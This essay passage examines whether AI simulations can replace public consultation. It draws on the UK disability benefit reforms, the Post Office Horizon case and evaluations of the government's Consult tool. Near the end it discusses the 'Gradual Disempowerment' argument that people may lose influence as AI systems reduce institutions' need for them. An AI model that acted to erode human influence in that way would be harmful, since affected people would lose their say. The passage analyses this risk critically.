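The most obvious reason is that a model learns from text, and nobody has written about a wrong that nobody has noticed. The best reply is that a model may be able to work out an objection it has not read. The British plans included a change to the Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps disabled people with extra costs. Someone who needs an aid to cook, wash, dress and use the toilet scores two points for each, for a total of eight, which is enough to qualify. Under the proposed rule, a claimant would also need at least four points for a single activity, so this person would lose the payment. A model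 could infer this from the rules alone and predict that such people would object. Good models can probably do this well for many rules, which is a serious use for them.

Simulation works less well for objections to what happens under a rule. Nobody could have deduced from the sub-postmasters' contract that Horizon would show false shortfalls in particular branches, or from Cornell's employment policy what a scientist would do in a lift. Someone had to report these events. An authority could supply a model with live records, but these would still omit whatever nobody had thought to record. Better models would therefore anticipate more of these objections, but not all of them. They might also help by suggesting what officials should ask people about.

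### The simulation may share the institution's mistakes

A simulation may also repeat the errors it should help to catch. Suppose that in 2005 the Post Office had trained software on its own files to predict which sub-postmasters had a genuine grievance. The files treated the shortfalls as theft or carelessness, so the software would have learned to do the same. A department that uses another company's general model avoids this problem, but it still writes the instructions and chooses which people to simulate and which questions to ask.

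Neuman's tests would reveal only some shared errors. Swapping the names of groups shows whether a model favours one group over another, but it does not reveal an assumption the model applies equally to every group, such as that a computer's accounts are correct.

But real people share their society's errors too. Some have adapted to an unfair arrangement, and some organise to defend it, as the women who campaigned against women's suffrage did. A model trained on campaigners' forums may share fewer of a department's assumptions than the department's staff do. An official could also compare models from different companies. This would probably expose some of each model's mistakes, since Pew found that two of them did well on partly different questions. But agreement between models would be weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because developers train the models on much of the same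 text.

How serious this problem is depends on how independent the simulation is from the institution. Researchers could measure this by checking whether models generate objections to past practices that an institution defended at the time. The models would have to be trained only on text from before each practice became a scandal, since any current model's training data includes accounts of Horizon.

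### Refusing, withdrawing and correcting the record

People can also reject the terms on which an official consults them. The British government asked 17 open questions about its benefit plans. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) reports that 33,220 of the 47,983 responses answered questions the government had not asked. Nearly all of these came from two surveys that a campaigning platform sent to its members.

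DPO Forum England counted 22 changes in the plans and complained that the government was consulting on only 11. The new rule for PIP was not among the 11. One consultation question asked only what support the government should give people who would lose PIP because of the new rule, and about half of those who answered said to keep the existing rules. Another asked how to safeguard people who use the department's services, and the most common answer was to stop the cuts.

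A competent model would probably have predicted that claimants would object to losing money, so this case does not show that people noticed something a simulation would have missed. But the respondents also changed the subject. An official could instruct simulated claimants to raise whatever matters to them, but she would decide whether to give that instruction and could discard the results, and campaign groups could not run their own surveys inside her simulation.

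People can also refuse to take part in a consultation. In *DWP launches entirely bogus Green Paper consultation*, Disability Rights UK wrote that it could not recommend taking part in the usual way, but feared that officials would treat a lack of responses as a lack of objections. Officials can learn something from a boycott only because the people boycotting could have replied.

People can also withdraw an agreement, as tenants might after their first winter with a new heating system, and they can correct what an official has written about them. A simulation built from Wood's unemployment claim would have repeated that she left for personal reasons, but Wood was later able to say what those reasons were.

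A defender of simulation can reply that people constantly speak for others who have not agreed to it. Members of Parliament represent voters who opposed them, and charities speak for people who have never joined. Officials can also ignore a real refusal as easily as a simulated one. That is a fair point, since consultation often gives people little power. But voters can remove a member of Parliament and supporters can leave a charity, while tenants cannot dismiss a simulation of themselves. An authority could publish the simulated answers and invite corrections, as Neuman suggests, but it would then be consulting real people again.

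Correcting the record depends partly on knowledge, so a model with more recent information would need less correction, but refusing or withdrawing requires authority. If a simulated tenant agrees to a rent rise, no real tenant has agreed to anything, however accurate the simulation is. This extends Habermas's point that an imagined person stops objecting when the person imagining her runs out of objections. A developer could program a model to keep generating refusals, but that would be the developer's choice.

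### What governments owe people whatever they learn

The remaining argument is entirely about authority. Neuman writes that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. Similarly, a judge who could predict a jury's verdict with certainty would still have to let the defendant speak.

DPO Forum England made a similar argument about the benefit plans. It described taking part as a human right and cited the Gunning principles, which guide public consultation in Britain. These legal principles require a government, among other things, to consult while its plans can still change and to give people enough information to respond intelligently. The Forum also pointed out that in January 2025 the High Court had ruled an earlier consultation on disability benefits unlawful because the department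 had not explained its proposals adequately.

The best reply is that consultation exists to improve decisions and people's lives, and a tiring consultation that changes nothing does neither. Some people might prefer an accurate simulation that officials act on to a real meeting that officials ignore. That preference would give them a reason to waive their right to a hearing, but only they can waive it. The people affected by the benefit plans did not seem eager to do so. About a fifth of those who answered the question about losing PIP asked the government to consult disabled people and their organisations, which suggests they did not think answering the question was enough.

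A duty to consult would hold even if the people affected were poor judges of what was wrong with a policy. It is therefore a good reason not to replace them, but no evidence that they are good detectors. The duty also doesn't apply equally to every decision. For example, an official who tests the wording of a reminder letter on a model probably wrongs nobody.

### AI that carries objections

The British government mostly uses AI to sort what real people have written. It runs around 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for government departments, developed a tool called Consult. The tool processes all the responses to a question and suggests a list of themes. Officials edit the list, and then Consult assigns each response to the themes it mentions.

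Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on the disability benefits consultation, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. It measured agreement between Consult and the reviewers with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. If a reviewer finds three themes in an answer and Consult finds two of them and no others, the score is 0.8.

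| | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. But the comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its themes and only corrected them. Suppose two people each change a different quarter of the entries in the same draft. Each still agrees with the draft on 75% of entries, but they agree with each other on only 50%. The draft would look better than the reviewers even if all their changes were improvements.

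Another evaluation suggests that people agree with such a tool more when they see its answers first. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute, that has analysed 200,000 responses. The tool scored 0.75 against people who had sorted the responses without seeing its work, and 0.93 against people who edited its output. The two tests used different questions, which may account for part of the gap. Unaided, the tool found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found, so the department recommends that people review its list of themes.

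Other results are encouraging. In an earlier consultation for the Scottish Government, Consult had an F1 score of 0.76, according to the press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. In a review of the water industry, it sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results (*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*). Demand now exceeds capacity, and *Consult* (2026), the tool's official sign-up page, says the government plans to offer it to all departments in 2027. Local councils have tried another tool, PlanAI, on responses to their development plans. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the tool helped with large volumes but could not replace planning officers' expertise.

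These tools are most likely to lose rare objections, which may be the most valuable ones. In the disability benefits test, reviewers found that 4.5% of answers made a point that no theme covered (about 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in the larger round of checks). The rate was almost the same for disabled respondents (4.41%) as for others (4.39%), so the list did not seem to miss disabled people's points more often. But when the team checked whether Consult ranked themes correctly, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. In the government's published tables, "Other" included everything outside the ten most common themes, along with answers that made no real point. For the last question, 64% of responses were in that category, though some also raised a common theme.

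Nick's complaint about the boiled egg would probably have ended up there. The final list of themes also depends on the officials whose policy people are criticising. They can rescue a rare theme they think is important, as they sometimes did here, but they can also drop one. The transport department's tool partly allows for this by searching specifically for rare themes, which it labels "golden insights".

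Still, these tools work with objections that people have actually made. If Consult misfiles a letter, the letter still exists. An official can search for it, a journalist can ask for it, and its writer can complain. There is no original to check against when a simulation misstates an objection.

### AI that invents objections, and delegates

Wang and colleagues name Synthetic Users among the companies already selling simulated respondents. Pew found an average error of 12 points with a leading model, which is a reason for caution, but a simulation doesn't need to be very accurate to help a firm choose between two packets of biscuits. If the simulation was wrong, the firm finds out when customers don't buy the biscuits. A housing authority gets no such correction, because its tenants can't easily go elsewhere, and they are the ones harmed by its mistake.

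AI delegates fall somewhere between passing on objections and inventing them. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that each citizen could have a software agent that learned her views and voted on laws for her. When the agent repeats something she has told it, it passes on her view. When it works out what she would think about a bill she has never heard of, it is closer to a simulation, though she chose it and can overrule it. This difference matters only if she sees what it has done in time to object.

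Delegates could help with some of the barriers that keep people from complaining. A program could explain a benefits plan in plain language on the day the government publishes it, or turn a tenant's angry voice message into a clear letter. A patient who found the complaints procedure too complicated might use it with such help. A delegate could not have spoken for Wood while she was too ashamed to tell anyone what had happened, though she might have found it easier to tell a program than an investigator. But a delegate that routinely spoke for people would also make it easier for them to stop paying attention, and they might notice fewer wrongs. Nobody seems to know yet whether this effect would be larger than the help delegates gave.

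### When institutions need people less

Even an accurately conveyed objection achieves little if nobody has a reason to act on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions heed people partly because they need them. If AI systems take over more of what people now do, that need may shrink, and people could lose influence gradually without anyone seizing power.

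Several earlier cases fit this argument. Factory owners listened to strikers because they needed the work done. AIDS patients could spoil a drug trial by sharing their pills, which gave researchers a reason to design trials that patients would accept. The threat to leave that Hirschman describes likewise means little to an organisation that would not miss the person leaving.

If the need for people shrinks, their objections remain equally good evidence, but officials have less reason to investigate them. People who expect nothing to change then stop complaining, as some hospital patients do, and officials can infer less from their silence. Simulated respondents could hide this drop in complaints. An authority that used simulated answers to offset falling response rates would still have a full set of charts every year, and might not notice that its tenants had stopped writing.

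The disability benefits case is partly a counterexample. Many of the claimants could not work, so the government did not depend on their labour, yet it withdrew the change to PIP. By then more than 100 of its own MPs had backed an amendment to stop the bill. The claimants and their supporters had influence because they could lobby and because their votes counted equally whether or not they had jobs.

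It is hard to know how well such rights would hold up if governments stopped depending on most people's work and taxes. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, though scholars dispute how much of this is due to oil. The argument also depends on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes gradual scenarios like this one, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

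The argument matters to a housing authority even if the forecast is wrong. An authority that replaced its tenants' replies with a simulation would already need the tenants less, at least as a source of information. Tenants who wanted protection that did not depend on being needed would probably find it easier to get before the switch than after it. One such protection is the right to have a court cancel a decision made without consulting them.
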